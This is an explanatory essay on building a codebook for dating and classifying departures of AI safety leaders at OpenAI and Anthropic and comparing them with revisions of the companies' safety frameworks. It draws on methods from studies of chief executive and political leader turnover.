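# Defining and dating safety leadership changes at AI companies

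## Why the dates of safety leadership changes matter

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on the dangers of those models, and have revised these policies several times since 2023. Over the same period, people who led safety work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have left or moved to other work. Journalists, researchers and former employees compare the dates of the policy revisions and the leadership changes, usually to support a claim that a company loosened its rules soon after a safety leader left.

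Claiming that one event came soon after another requires judgment. Someone has to decide which changes count as events, on which day each event happened, and how long a gap still counts as "soon". Two careful people can decide differently on the same evidence, so that one finds a sequence and the other does not. A list of safety leadership changes therefore needs a codebook, which is a set of written rules for including, classifying and dating events.

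The order of events helps show who could have influenced a decision. Suppose a company adopts a weaker policy in April. A head of safety who left in March had no part in the final decision, though she may have written the first draft. If she left in May, she may have approved the policy, or opposed it and resigned over it. An error of a few weeks in either date can reverse the order of events and misrepresent her role.

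### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what current models can do. A legal definition has to be more precise and may be based on the amount of computation used in training. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California and European Union rules. Unlike the company's older Preparedness Framework, it depends on legal thresholds of this sort.

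A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, tracks three areas of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each. A model reaches the High threshold when it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI may deploy such a model only with safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk. The Critical threshold is for new kinds of threats, and a model that reaches it also needs safeguards during development. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests and compiles the results in a report. An internal group reviews the report and makes a recommendation, and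 the chief executive or a designee decides.

Anthropic's counterpart is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta's is the Frontier AI Framework.

Anyone compiling a list can take the dates for OpenAI and Anthropic from the companies themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is dated 18 December 2023 on its title page, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the OpenAI post that accompanied version 2, has the same date as version 2 itself. Anthropic keeps a list of RSP versions and their effective dates. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added the Frontier Governance Framework and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework but published no new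 text that day.

| Developer | Document | Date | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | 18 December 2023 | First version |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | Two thresholds, High and Critical; persuasion no longer covered |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Separate document for legal duties |
| OpenAI | Revision of the Preparedness Framework | Announced 18 August 2026 | Intention only |
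| Anthropic | RSP 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| Anthropic | RSP 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Interval between evaluations extended from three months to six |
| Anthropic | RSP 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; public safety roadmaps and risk reports |

OpenAI was slow to write up the revision to its framework that it announced in August. On 1 September, *Path to Astra*, its assessment of a new model, still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify its newest practices.

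Press accounts are a poor substitute for the companies' own pages for dating changes. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the Preparedness Framework dates to 2023. But OpenAI's change log for version 2 has twelve entries, including new categories, thresholds and reports. Someone compiling a list of changes from the news story could easily miss that a second version existed.

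One company's document can help date another company's policy. In a footnote to version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published on 15 April 2025, OpenAI called Meta's Frontier AI Framework "recent", so Meta had published it by then. A citation like this gives only the latest possible publication date.

### Units and posts that recur

Lists of leadership changes refer to the same few teams and posts, often without explaining them.

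- Superalignment was an OpenAI research team that worked on how people could keep control of AI systems much more capable than themselves.
- Preparedness is the team that OpenAI set up to drive the Preparedness Framework; OpenAI (2025) describes its task as identifying, forecasting and quantifying dangerous capabilities.
- Safety Systems is the OpenAI team that researches and builds protections for the company's models.
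- AGI Readiness advised OpenAI on how well the company and the wider world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most kinds of work.
- Mission Alignment worked to make OpenAI's mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, understood inside and outside the company.
- The Safety Advisory Group is a body of OpenAI leaders from several departments who oversee the Preparedness Framework and advise on whether safeguards suffice.
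- The Responsible Scaling Officer is the member of Anthropic's staff who answers for how the company carries out the RSP.

Some of these posts have a formal role in revising a framework. At OpenAI, the Head of Safety Systems and the Head of Preparedness can propose updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework before the company's leadership decides. A vacancy in one of these roles could plausibly affect a revision. Mission Alignment had no such role under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, so a change in its leadership is weaker evidence of an effect on a revision, even when the dates fit.

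### What counts as an event

A leadership change event is a change in who holds a safety leader's role or in the authority that role carries. A resignation clearly qualifies. A reorganisation that leaves the same person with fewer decisions to make also qualifies, but such changes are much harder to see, and only some published lists include them.

A codebook also needs rules for which revisions to count. Anthropic lists nine versions of the RSP, which makes eight revisions, but only two of those have whole-number versions. Counting only those two would omit version 2.2, which Anthropic called a minor revision because it amended a single footnote. That footnote concerned which threats Anthropic's security standard for its more capable models must protect against. The earlier text explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, while the new text excluded sophisticated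 insiders generally. A researcher looking for loosened rules would therefore want to include version 2.2.

Calling a safety policy "loosened" is a judgement, and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divided readers. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk but would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable safeguards. OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a risk under the framework and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protection. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments by no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given further training for a particular use), though he said he was happy overall to see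 the update.

The text of version 2 supports part of the criticism. Models fine-tuned from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that their capabilities have grown significantly. The clause about rivals is narrower than its critics suggested, because OpenAI may use it only if overall risk does not meaningfully increase, if it acknowledges the adjustment publicly, and if its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. Version 2 also made AI self-improvement a separate tracked category and introduced a separate report on safeguards. Recording each clause in its own entry would show where the framework loosened and where it tightened, which a single entry reading "loosened" would hide.

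The third version of Anthropic's policy raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a "voluntary framework", and separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Most coders would call that a loosening. But the 2026 version also introduced regular public risk reports, with provision for outside review, so a coder who scored only transparency would record a tightening.

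The choice of document matters too. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Thirteen months later, it named harmful manipulation as one of four risk categories in its Frontier Governance Framework, though it called its approach exploratory and said that monitoring after release might address the risk better than testing before release. A list of changes based only on the Preparedness Framework would include the removal but miss the later addition.

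### When the event happened

A document can have more than one date. Anthropic (2026) announced RSP 3.0 on the day it took effect. But in February 2026 Anthropic gave staff an update to a related policy, on how employees can report breaches of the RSP, and it posted the update publicly on 24 March. The gap was between 24 and 51 days, depending on the day in February. Whether an employee who left on 10 March left before or after the change depends on which date is used.

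OpenAI's revision is unfinished, which leaves more choice in how to date it. Suppose a safety leader left on 1 September 2026. The revision came two weeks before the departure if it is dated from the announcement on 18 August, but after the departure if it is dated from publication of a new text. Meanwhile, the company had changed its practice. It paused one kind of training for two weeks and, after 7 August, required monitoring whenever its Astra model used tools. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases, which are structured arguments that a risk is acceptable, as a process the company had already introduced. A list-maker has to say whether "the rules" means the document or the practice, and this is harder when the document takes a long time to draft.

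These dates at least come from the companies. People often leave a role before anyone outside the company hears about it, and many lists record only the date the news came out.

### What counts as soon

Writers seldom specify how soon one event followed another. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that version 2 of the Preparedness Framework came "shortly after" reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews, but didn't say how long after. A codebook replaces the phrase with a window, the longest gap allowed between two events for the first to count as coming shortly before the second.

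The effect of a time window depends on how often a company revises its policy. Anthropic put RSP versions 3.0 to 3.4 into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, with at most 43 days between consecutive versions. A departure on any day from 24 February to 7 July would therefore be followed by a revision within a 60-day window, but not if the codebook counts only whole-number versions.

At OpenAI, 484 days separate the beta from version 2. The same 60-day window covers only departures from 14 February 2025 onwards, about one-eighth of that interval. So a list that uses the same window for both companies will include more departures followed by revisions at Anthropic in the first half of 2026, even if people leave both companies at the same rate and for reasons unrelated to the revisions.

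Longer windows include events that happen on the companies' regular schedules. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, and OpenAI has committed to reviewing the Preparedness Framework at least once a year. A twelve-month window after any change in the group's membership should therefore include a review of the framework.

### Why no official register exists

No public authority keeps a register of who leads safety work at AI companies, and the companies have not committed to keeping one. Their publication commitments cover models and documents. OpenAI commits to publishing material updates to its Frontier Governance Framework, with reasons, within 30 days. The framework lists the Head of Preparedness and the Head of Safety Systems by job title only, and OpenAI does not promise to report when the people in those jobs change. Disclosure rules for listed companies cover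 only directors and the most senior officers, which leaves out most heads of safety teams.

The chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can change without any public record. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and the chair, may reappoint members when their terms end, and expects the chair to rotate. The chair makes any final decision the group needs about its advice. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not commit the company to publishing the members' or chair's names or to announcing a rotation.

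Companies provide version numbers and dates for one side of the comparison, but the list-maker has to assemble the record of leadership changes from press reports, social media posts and the occasional company statement. Most of the uncertainty in a claimed sequence comes from the leadership changes.

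## Who counts as a safety leader

Johannes Heidecke, who left OpenAI in July 2026, would appear on almost any list of departed safety leaders. He had run the Safety Systems team for two years, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. In that post, he could propose updates to the company's Frontier Governance Framework. Fortune (2026) counted him among OpenAI's high-profile departures, and headlines called him the company's head of safety. Most people on published lists meet only some of these criteria, so anyone writing a codebook has to choose which criteria determine who counts.

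### Four inclusion rules

A rule of formal authority counts only people whose post gives them a part in decisions under the company's safety framework. At OpenAI, these are the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Preparedness and the Head of Safety Systems. At Anthropic, it is the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to filling that post, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The rule suits a list used to compare departures with revisions to the framework, because the framework states who could have shaped those revisions. Two coders who read the same text should rarely disagree.

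The rule should, however, cover only posts that exist for the sake of safety and leave out general offices such as chief executive. OpenAI's chief executive or a designee makes the final decision under the Preparedness Framework, and the board's Safety and Security Committee makes recommendations on critical safety matters. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had left that committee by September 2024, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an April 2025 article in the AI newsletter Obsolete. His leaving was strictly a change in formal safety authority, but few people would call it the loss of a safety leader. Restricting the rule to people who work mainly on safety would be too narrow, because Anthropic has given its safety post to founders who also hold other senior jobs.

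Under a team-head rule, anyone who runs a team that works on safety counts as a safety leader. Team heads usually choose what their team tests and supply much of the evidence that decision-makers see. They can also influence the text of a framework. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a former Head of Preparedness, was closely involved in preparing version 2 of the company's framework. The rule also works at companies whose frameworks name no posts. But a title may carry little power. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Aleksander Mądry, Candela's predecessor, was at one point the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If so, the other heads of safety teams had little say at the time.

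A rank-based definition counts anyone who has a "chief" title, is a vice president or heads a company-wide function, provided that their job covers AI risks. Executives set budgets and release dates, so a team head who isn't an executive may not get what the team needs. OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the computing power the company had promised, according to press reporting cited by Obsolete. Senior departures are also harder to hide. Without the requirement that the job cover AI risks, however, the list would include people who had no safety duties. Fortune's August 2026 roundup, for example, included Heidecke alongside the head of a video app and the head of enterprise sales.

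A rule based on public standing counts anyone the press treats as a safety figure. The argument for it is that people can have influence without a formal leadership role. Colleagues may listen to a respected researcher who has no team, and outsiders often learn of an internal dispute only because such a person resigns and describes it. The broadest lists include safety staff of any rank. Fortune (2024), for example, used information from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, to list departed AGI safety researchers, including Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. Such a list is useful for measuring how much safety expertise a company has lost, but not for identifying who was in charge.

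### Two lists of OpenAI departures

Obsolete named seven people in April 2025. Gizmodo, a technology news site, named five in a timeline it published in July 2026, after Heidecke's exit. Only two people appear on both lists.

| Person | Safety role at OpenAI | April 2025 list | July 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-leader of Superalignment | Yes | No |
| Jan Leike | Co-leader of Superalignment | Yes | Yes |
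| Aleksander Mądry | Head of Preparedness | Yes | No |
| John Schulman | Alignment lead | Yes | No |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | Yes | Yes |
| Lilian Weng | Safety lead | Yes | No |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Head of Preparedness | Yes | No |
| Andrea Vallone | Leader of safety research on mental health | Left later | Yes |
| Joshua Achiam | Head of Mission Alignment, then chief futurist | Left later | Yes |
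| Johannes Heidecke | Head of Safety Systems | Left later | Yes |

Part of the difference comes from timing, since Vallone, Achiam and Heidecke were still at OpenAI in April 2025. For the period both lists cover, Obsolete's list has seven people and Gizmodo's has two.

Obsolete's list comes close to following the headship rule. All seven people on it had led a safety team or a field of safety work, and it includes people who moved to other work inside OpenAI as well as people who left. Mądry, Weng and Schulman were also original members of the Safety and Security Committee, so they would pass a test of formal authority too.

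The five people on Gizmodo's list had also all led something, which again suggests that a safety leader is someone who heads something, but no version of that rule produces the list. Sutskever led Superalignment with Leike and left in the same month, yet only Leike appears. Both former heads of Preparedness are missing. A rule against internal moves would not explain their absence, because the timeline includes Achiam's move to chief futurist. The Preparedness post also still existed, since Chen (2026) noted in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that OpenAI had hired a new head that year. Gizmodo's writer most likely missed the Preparedness heads because OpenAI announced neither Mądry's move nor Candela's. He called safety leadership "loosely defined" and admitted that he might be missing details. The timeline is a light-hearted news item, and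 researchers should not use it as a data set.

The omissions affect what a reader would conclude about the Preparedness Framework, which was revised in April 2025. The last departure before the revision on Gizmodo's timeline is Brundage's, in October 2024, nearly six months earlier. On Obsolete's list it is Candela's, only weeks earlier. Only Obsolete's list therefore shows a leadership change in the 60 days before version 2 came out, and Candela had helped prepare the new text.

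Other writers count different people as safety leaders. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* described Chloé Bakalar, who worked on ethics, as the latest in a "string of safety leaders" to leave. The Chinese business article *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026) included Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, among the technical safety and alignment specialists the company had lost. Murati was very senior, but her job covered all of OpenAI's technology.

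### Seven hard cases

**Sandhini Agarwal** may have had more formal authority over safety decisions than anyone on Gizmodo's timeline. Her name is known only because a journalist asked. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that she had led the Safety Advisory Group for two months and made "all of the evaluation calls" about which safeguards were necessary.

She left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, which says she "previously led AI safety teams". If her one-year term as chair began in February 2025, it ended around February 2026 unless the company reappointed her. She may still have been chair when she left, or she may have handed over the role five months earlier without public notice, in which case the rule of formal authority puts the event in February. "Previously" could also mean that she stopped leading the safety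 teams before she left. Her title at departure is also unclear.

**Joshua Achiam.** Achiam no longer ran a team when he resigned. In February 2026, OpenAI moved his seven staff to other teams and made him chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, left it unclear whether he would have any staff in the new job. As chief futurist, he mainly assessed the risks and benefits of AI's rise, and he also worked on government regulation with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, according to 莊's Taiwanese news report *OpenAI再失一名元老*. Under the headship rule, the February change therefore counts, but the July resignation does not.

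吕 wrote that Achiam also lost the power to review products before launch when he became chief futurist. That would be a loss of formal authority, but the article gives no source for the claim, and version 2 of the Preparedness Framework gave Mission Alignment no such role. A coder should not record the loss without better evidence. Achiam's seniority and reputation are easier to establish. He had been at the company for about nine years and had testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman about a heated argument with Musk over AI safety.

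The headlines about Achiam show how a press label can make someone sound more senior than they are. On 9 July Chang (2026) published *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, about an executive in safety and policy who would leave on 24 July. 莊 gives the same leaving date for Achiam, so he is almost certainly the "safety chief". Two days later, Chen's headline was also about OpenAI's head of safety leaving, but it referred to Heidecke. Someone working from headlines could record two heads of safety leaving in one week, or mistake the two men for one.

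On 15 October 2024, Anthropic said in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, would succeed Sam McCandlish, its chief technology officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. McCandlish had held the post for the previous year. Both men are co-founders. The announcement gives no separate starting date for Kaplan, so 15 October is the date to record. Version 2.0 of the policy took effect on the same day.

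McCandlish stayed on as chief technology officer, so a list of resignations would miss the handover. The headship rule would probably miss it too, because the officer does not necessarily run a safety team. In the same post, Anthropic advertised for a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the teams that do the work. A codebook should specify whether that job also counts.

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, and news outlets gave him three different ranks. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) described him as a researcher. NDTV's headline, *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*, called him head of all AI safety at the company, but the article correctly called him head of the safeguards research team. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*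 describes his role most fully: he had led the Safeguards Research Team since its launch in 2025, and the team studied how to reduce misuse of AI, including for bioterrorism.

Sharma had no known formal role under the Responsible Scaling Policy. The known post, Responsible Scaling Officer, had passed to Kaplan. In 2024 Anthropic also listed five teams that helped to manage risk through the policy: the Frontier Red Team, Trust & Safety, Security and Compliance, Alignment Science and a team for the policy itself. Sharma's team did not yet exist, so its absence from the list is weak evidence. He did write one of the company's early safety cases, and Anthropic modelled parts of its assessment process on safety cases, so his work may well have informed decisions under the policy, but that would not give him authority over them. His entry under formal authority should therefore be "none found",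 which a later source could change.

**Chloé Bakalar** joined OpenAI in August 2025 and left in July 2026 without a public announcement. According to Free Press Journal's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?*, she worked on ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and debates about machine consciousness. None of these is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. Press accounts call her head of ethics, but she was the company's only dedicated ethicist, so she probably had no team to lead. She counts by rank if the codebook includes "head of" titles and treats ethics as part of AI risk. Tom's Guide treated it that way, describing her as a senior leader whose job involved the risks of increasingly powerful AI.

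**David Robinson.** Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, published on 3 October 2026, Constantin (2026) reported that Robinson had resigned and had argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI was not taking enough care. Leading one strand of a team's work is different from running the team, so only the rule of public standing includes him unless evidence shows that he had his own staff or a part in framework decisions.

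**Jacob Coxon.** Coxon worked on Anthropic's pretraining team, not in safety, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, when it learns from huge quantities of data. But he gave safety as his reason for resigning in September 2026, and the coverage followed his account. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called him a whistleblower and reported that his resignation post had passed 115 million views. PBS led with his claim that the companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gave the resignation its own entry, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards.

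Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that two people who did lead safety teams at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon: Evan Hubinger, the alignment science lead, and Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team. Both were still at Anthropic at the time, so Coxon's exit did not change who held safety authority there. It may still have put pressure on Anthropic to change its policy. A researcher interested in that pressure could keep a separate list of public protests that would also include Hubinger's and Marks's statements.

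### The cases under each rule

In the table below, "public standing" means that at least one news outlet presented the change as a safety departure. "Unclear" means that the public evidence is consistent with either answer. If a column contains an "unclear" entry, its total is a range.

| Case | Formal authority | Team headship | Rank | Public standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal leaves OpenAI, July 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
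| Achiam resigns from OpenAI, July 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | None found | Yes | No | Yes |
| McCandlish hands over to Kaplan at Anthropic, October 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bakalar leaves OpenAI, July 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Robinson leaves OpenAI, reported October 2026 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | No | No | No | Yes |
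| **Total** | **1–2** | **1–2** | **3–4** | **6** |

The same seven cases produce between one and six events, depending on the rule. The cases are deliberately difficult, so the totals don't measure how often safety leaders leave, but the choice of rule can still determine whether departures appear to cluster. In the 60 days before OpenAI announced its planned revision on 18 August 2026, Heidecke's departure counts under every rule. A rule based on public standing also counts the departures of Agarwal, Achiam and Bakalar, for a total of four. A rule based on formal authority adds Agarwal's at most, for a total of one or two.

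A narrow rule gives few events, each involving a person who could plausibly have affected a framework. But a list-maker would miss an unannounced change of chair in OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which the rule should include. Anthropic announced its handover, so the list could show more turnover there simply because Anthropic published more, and OpenAI's row could be empty even if the group's chair had changed.

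The broad rule includes people such as Sharma, whose influence a formal test would miss. But it depends on who speaks out and on what journalists find interesting. Most public criticism of this kind was aimed at OpenAI until Coxon's resignation, as Nolan observed, so a broad list will tend to be longer for OpenAI whatever the real rate of change. Because the broad rule relies on public standing, it also leaves out the handover from McCandlish to Kaplan, the only one of the seven cases with clear formal authority.

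For comparison with framework revisions, the most defensible main list includes anyone who had formal authority or headed a team, since both groups had a recognisable way to influence the framework's text. This rule gives two events, or three if Agarwal still held one of her roles when she left. The other cases can stay in the file, with a column for each rule, so that readers who prefer a broader definition can recount. The main rule has to be set in the codebook before anyone compares the dates, because someone who already knows that Bakalar left a month before an announcement will find it harder to judge fairly whether ethics is part of safety.

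## Resignation, dismissal, reassignment and quiet role change

After deciding whose roles count, a list-maker classifies what happened to the people who held them. Most cases can be sorted by whether the person left the company and who decided on the change.

| Type | Left the company? | Who decided? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation | Yes | The person | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 |
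| Dismissal | Yes | The company | Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI, reported February 2026 |
| Imposed reassignment | No | The company | Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI, July 2024 |
| Chosen reassignment | No | The person | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, OpenAI, 2025, by his own account |

The second question sometimes has no clear answer. Companies negotiate exits with their executives, and people resign after a reorganisation has changed their jobs. Johannes Heidecke, for example, left OpenAI as it folded its safety work into research. In August 2026 Axios cited an unnamed source who saw the summer's departures, including those of the head of safety and the chief futurist, as an overdue clear-out of underperforming leaders. If so, the company helped bring about exits that looked like resignations. One unnamed source is not enough evidence to recode them as dismissals, but a codebook should allow "both" and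 "not known" as answers.

Whether the company announced the change needs its own column. A quiet role change is a reassignment or loss of authority that the company did not announce when it happened. The person may have asked for it, as Candela's account suggests, or may not have wanted it.

### Leave, interim appointments and vacant posts

Someone on leave keeps the title but stops doing the job. Axios reported that Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's second most senior executive, took leave for health reasons, left her post in July 2026 and stayed on as an adviser. She was not a safety leader, but if a head of safety did the same, a list-maker could count the start of the leave, the formal exit, or neither, since the person still advises the company. A list-maker tracking authority should date the change from the start of the leave, mark it as provisional, and relabel it as a temporary absence if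 the person returns.

Interim appointments also need a rule. *Data on departure reasons in US CEO turnover over fiscal years 1992-2020* excludes interim chief executives who stayed for less than two years. That cut-off is too long for safety posts. Candela took over OpenAI's Preparedness team in July 2024 and had left it by April 2025. A coder who judged that he was only standing in for Mądry would have to exclude his whole tenure, even though he helped prepare version 2 of the Preparedness Framework in that time. It would be better to include anyone who exercised the full authority of the post and to mark the appointment as interim.

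A vacancy is easy to miss in a list of people, because the list has no row for an empty post. After Candela moved, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. OpenAI later hired a new Head of Preparedness. A list-maker should therefore record both when each holder started and when the previous one stopped, so that readers can see the gap.

### How researchers classify chief executives' exits

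People who study chief executives also struggle to find out whether the executive or the board decided on a departure. *CEO Succession Practices* (2019), a report by the business research group The Conference Board, says companies seldom report dismissals as such. The group therefore identifies them with a rule that depends partly on whether the chief executive was under 64. *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) points out that firms need not reveal the true reason for an exit and may be less likely to do so after a firing. It cites a study of private board minutes that found forced exits nobody could have identified from public information.

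A popular rule for separating forced from voluntary exits goes back to Parrino (1997), in *CEO turnover and outside succession*. Huson, Malatesta and Parrino (2002), in *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance*, set out a version of it that works in four steps:

1. Code the exit as forced if The Wall Street Journal reported that the company fired the chief executive or forced him out, or that he left over policy differences.
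2. If he was under 60, code it provisionally as forced unless the Journal gave the reason as death, poor health or another position, including one inside the firm.
3. If he was under 60 and retiring, code it provisionally as forced unless the firm announced the retirement at least six months ahead.
4. Search the business press for the provisional cases, and change the code to voluntary if he took a comparable post elsewhere or left for personal or business reasons unrelated to the firm.

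Huson and colleagues classified 16% of 1,344 successions at large American firms between 1971 and 1994 as forced.

The age test would not work for safety leaders. The median chief executive in that sample left at 63, while the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026 were 27, 28 and 32. If nearly everyone on a list is under 60, the coder must presume at the second step that the company forced out anyone who gave no accepted reason. Sharma, for example, announced his own decision to leave Anthropic but, as CNN reported, did not say why. The coder would have to classify him provisionally as forced out and then find evidence that he wasn't.

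The clause on policy differences can classify a voluntary resignation as forced. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leadership about its core priorities until they "reached a breaking point". The first step would count his exit as forced, although he chose to leave. That classification may suit research on whether boards and chief executives fell out, but on a list of safety leaders it would label the best-known resignations in protest as dismissals.

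### An open database of exits

For *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021) relied on people to read press coverage and company filings instead of using an age threshold. They started with 6,575 possible successions at large, medium-sized and small listed American companies. They discarded 2,434 that were not real departures, such as cases where only the company's name had changed, and sorted the other 4,141 into eight categories.

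| Category | Departures, 2000–2018 |
|---|---|
| Death in office | 48 |
| Illness | 69 |
| Dismissal for job performance | 870 |
| Dismissal for personal conduct | 153 |
| Retirement | 2,193 |
| New opportunity | 117 |
| Other, including interim chiefs and mergers | 649 |
| Too little information | 42 |

Dismissals make up about a quarter of the total. To find them, the team ran an automated news search that returned 28,424 articles, and paid online workers to pick out the 5,242 about a chief executive's departure. Undergraduates then read the coverage and assigned codes, while two doctoral students supervised them and checked every entry. An outside company coded the last 1,287 cases after the pandemic stopped in-person work. An independent coder recoded 200 cases, and 87% of the codes matched, a figure not adjusted for chance agreement.

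Agreement was much lower between research teams. Gentry and colleagues compared the dismissals they had recorded with those in three earlier datasets and found correlations between 0.43 and 0.62, with disagreement on 10 to 25% of cases. Some of the disagreement came from mistakes, but much of the rest came from rules of thumb. Ray Irani, for instance, stepped down as head of Occidental Petroleum at 75 and stayed on as executive chairman. One dataset recorded this as an ordinary succession, on the reasoning that boards rarely keep someone they have dismissed. But large investors had been demanding change, and Gentry and colleagues concluded that Irani had negotiated his own removal.

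The two methods also start from opposite assumptions. Gentry and colleagues assumed that an exit was voluntary unless they found sufficient evidence that it was not. Suppose a 35-year-old head of safety leaves, the company thanks her, and neither side gives a reason. Parrino's rule would code her exit as forced, while Gentry and colleagues' rule would code it as voluntary. Information about safety leaders is often this thin, so many entries would depend on the default. It is better to code such exits as "not known", even if that leaves gaps in the list.

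Jenter and Lewellen propose giving up the distinction between forced and voluntary exits. They assume that departures at the best-performing firms are unrelated to performance, and attribute any higher rate at weaker firms to poor results. Exits classed as voluntary under Parrino's rule rise from 6.8% a year among the top performers to 13.7% among the worst. On their assumption, about half of the "voluntary" exits at the worst firms would not have happened if results had been good. They estimate that poor performance causes 38 to 55% of all departures, roughly twice the share that earlier studies called forced. The method needs thousands of departures and a common measure of performance. AI safety has neither, so nobody could use it to estimate how many safety leaders left because of disputes over safety.

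Gentry and colleagues' record-keeping does carry over. Each entry has a short narrative and links to its sources, so another researcher can disagree with a code and change it. The version published as *Open Sourced Database for CEO Dismissal 1992-2023* (2021), last updated in October 2024, includes a change log and an invitation to submit corrections.

### Exit types for political leaders

Political scientists can more easily find out who holds office, but they still have to decide how much to infer about why someone lost it. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes a dataset of leaders in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004 that sorts their exits into four types. A regular exit follows the country's rules and conventions, as when a leader retires, reaches a term limit or loses an election. An irregular exit breaks them, usually through force or the threat of it. The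 other two types are removal by another state and natural death, which also includes illness and suicide.

*リーダーをめぐるデータセット*, a textbook column from the Japanese publisher Yuhikaku, counts 1,955 regular exits by leaders, or 64.63% of the total. That category is too coarse for some purposes, so a supplementary dataset, *Regular Turnover Details*, adds how the leader left and how the successor was related to the outgoing leader. Its compiler gives the example of a president who steps down under a constitutional rule and hands over to a long-standing heir. Counting such an exit as a success for foreign pressure would be a mistake.

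Two Archigos rules would work well for safety posts. The first is to record whoever actually held power. Rafael Trujillo was not formally president of the Dominican Republic between 1938 and 1942, but Goemans and colleagues count him as its leader for those years. By the same reasoning, a head of safety who keeps the title but no longer has any say over releases has already lost the role.

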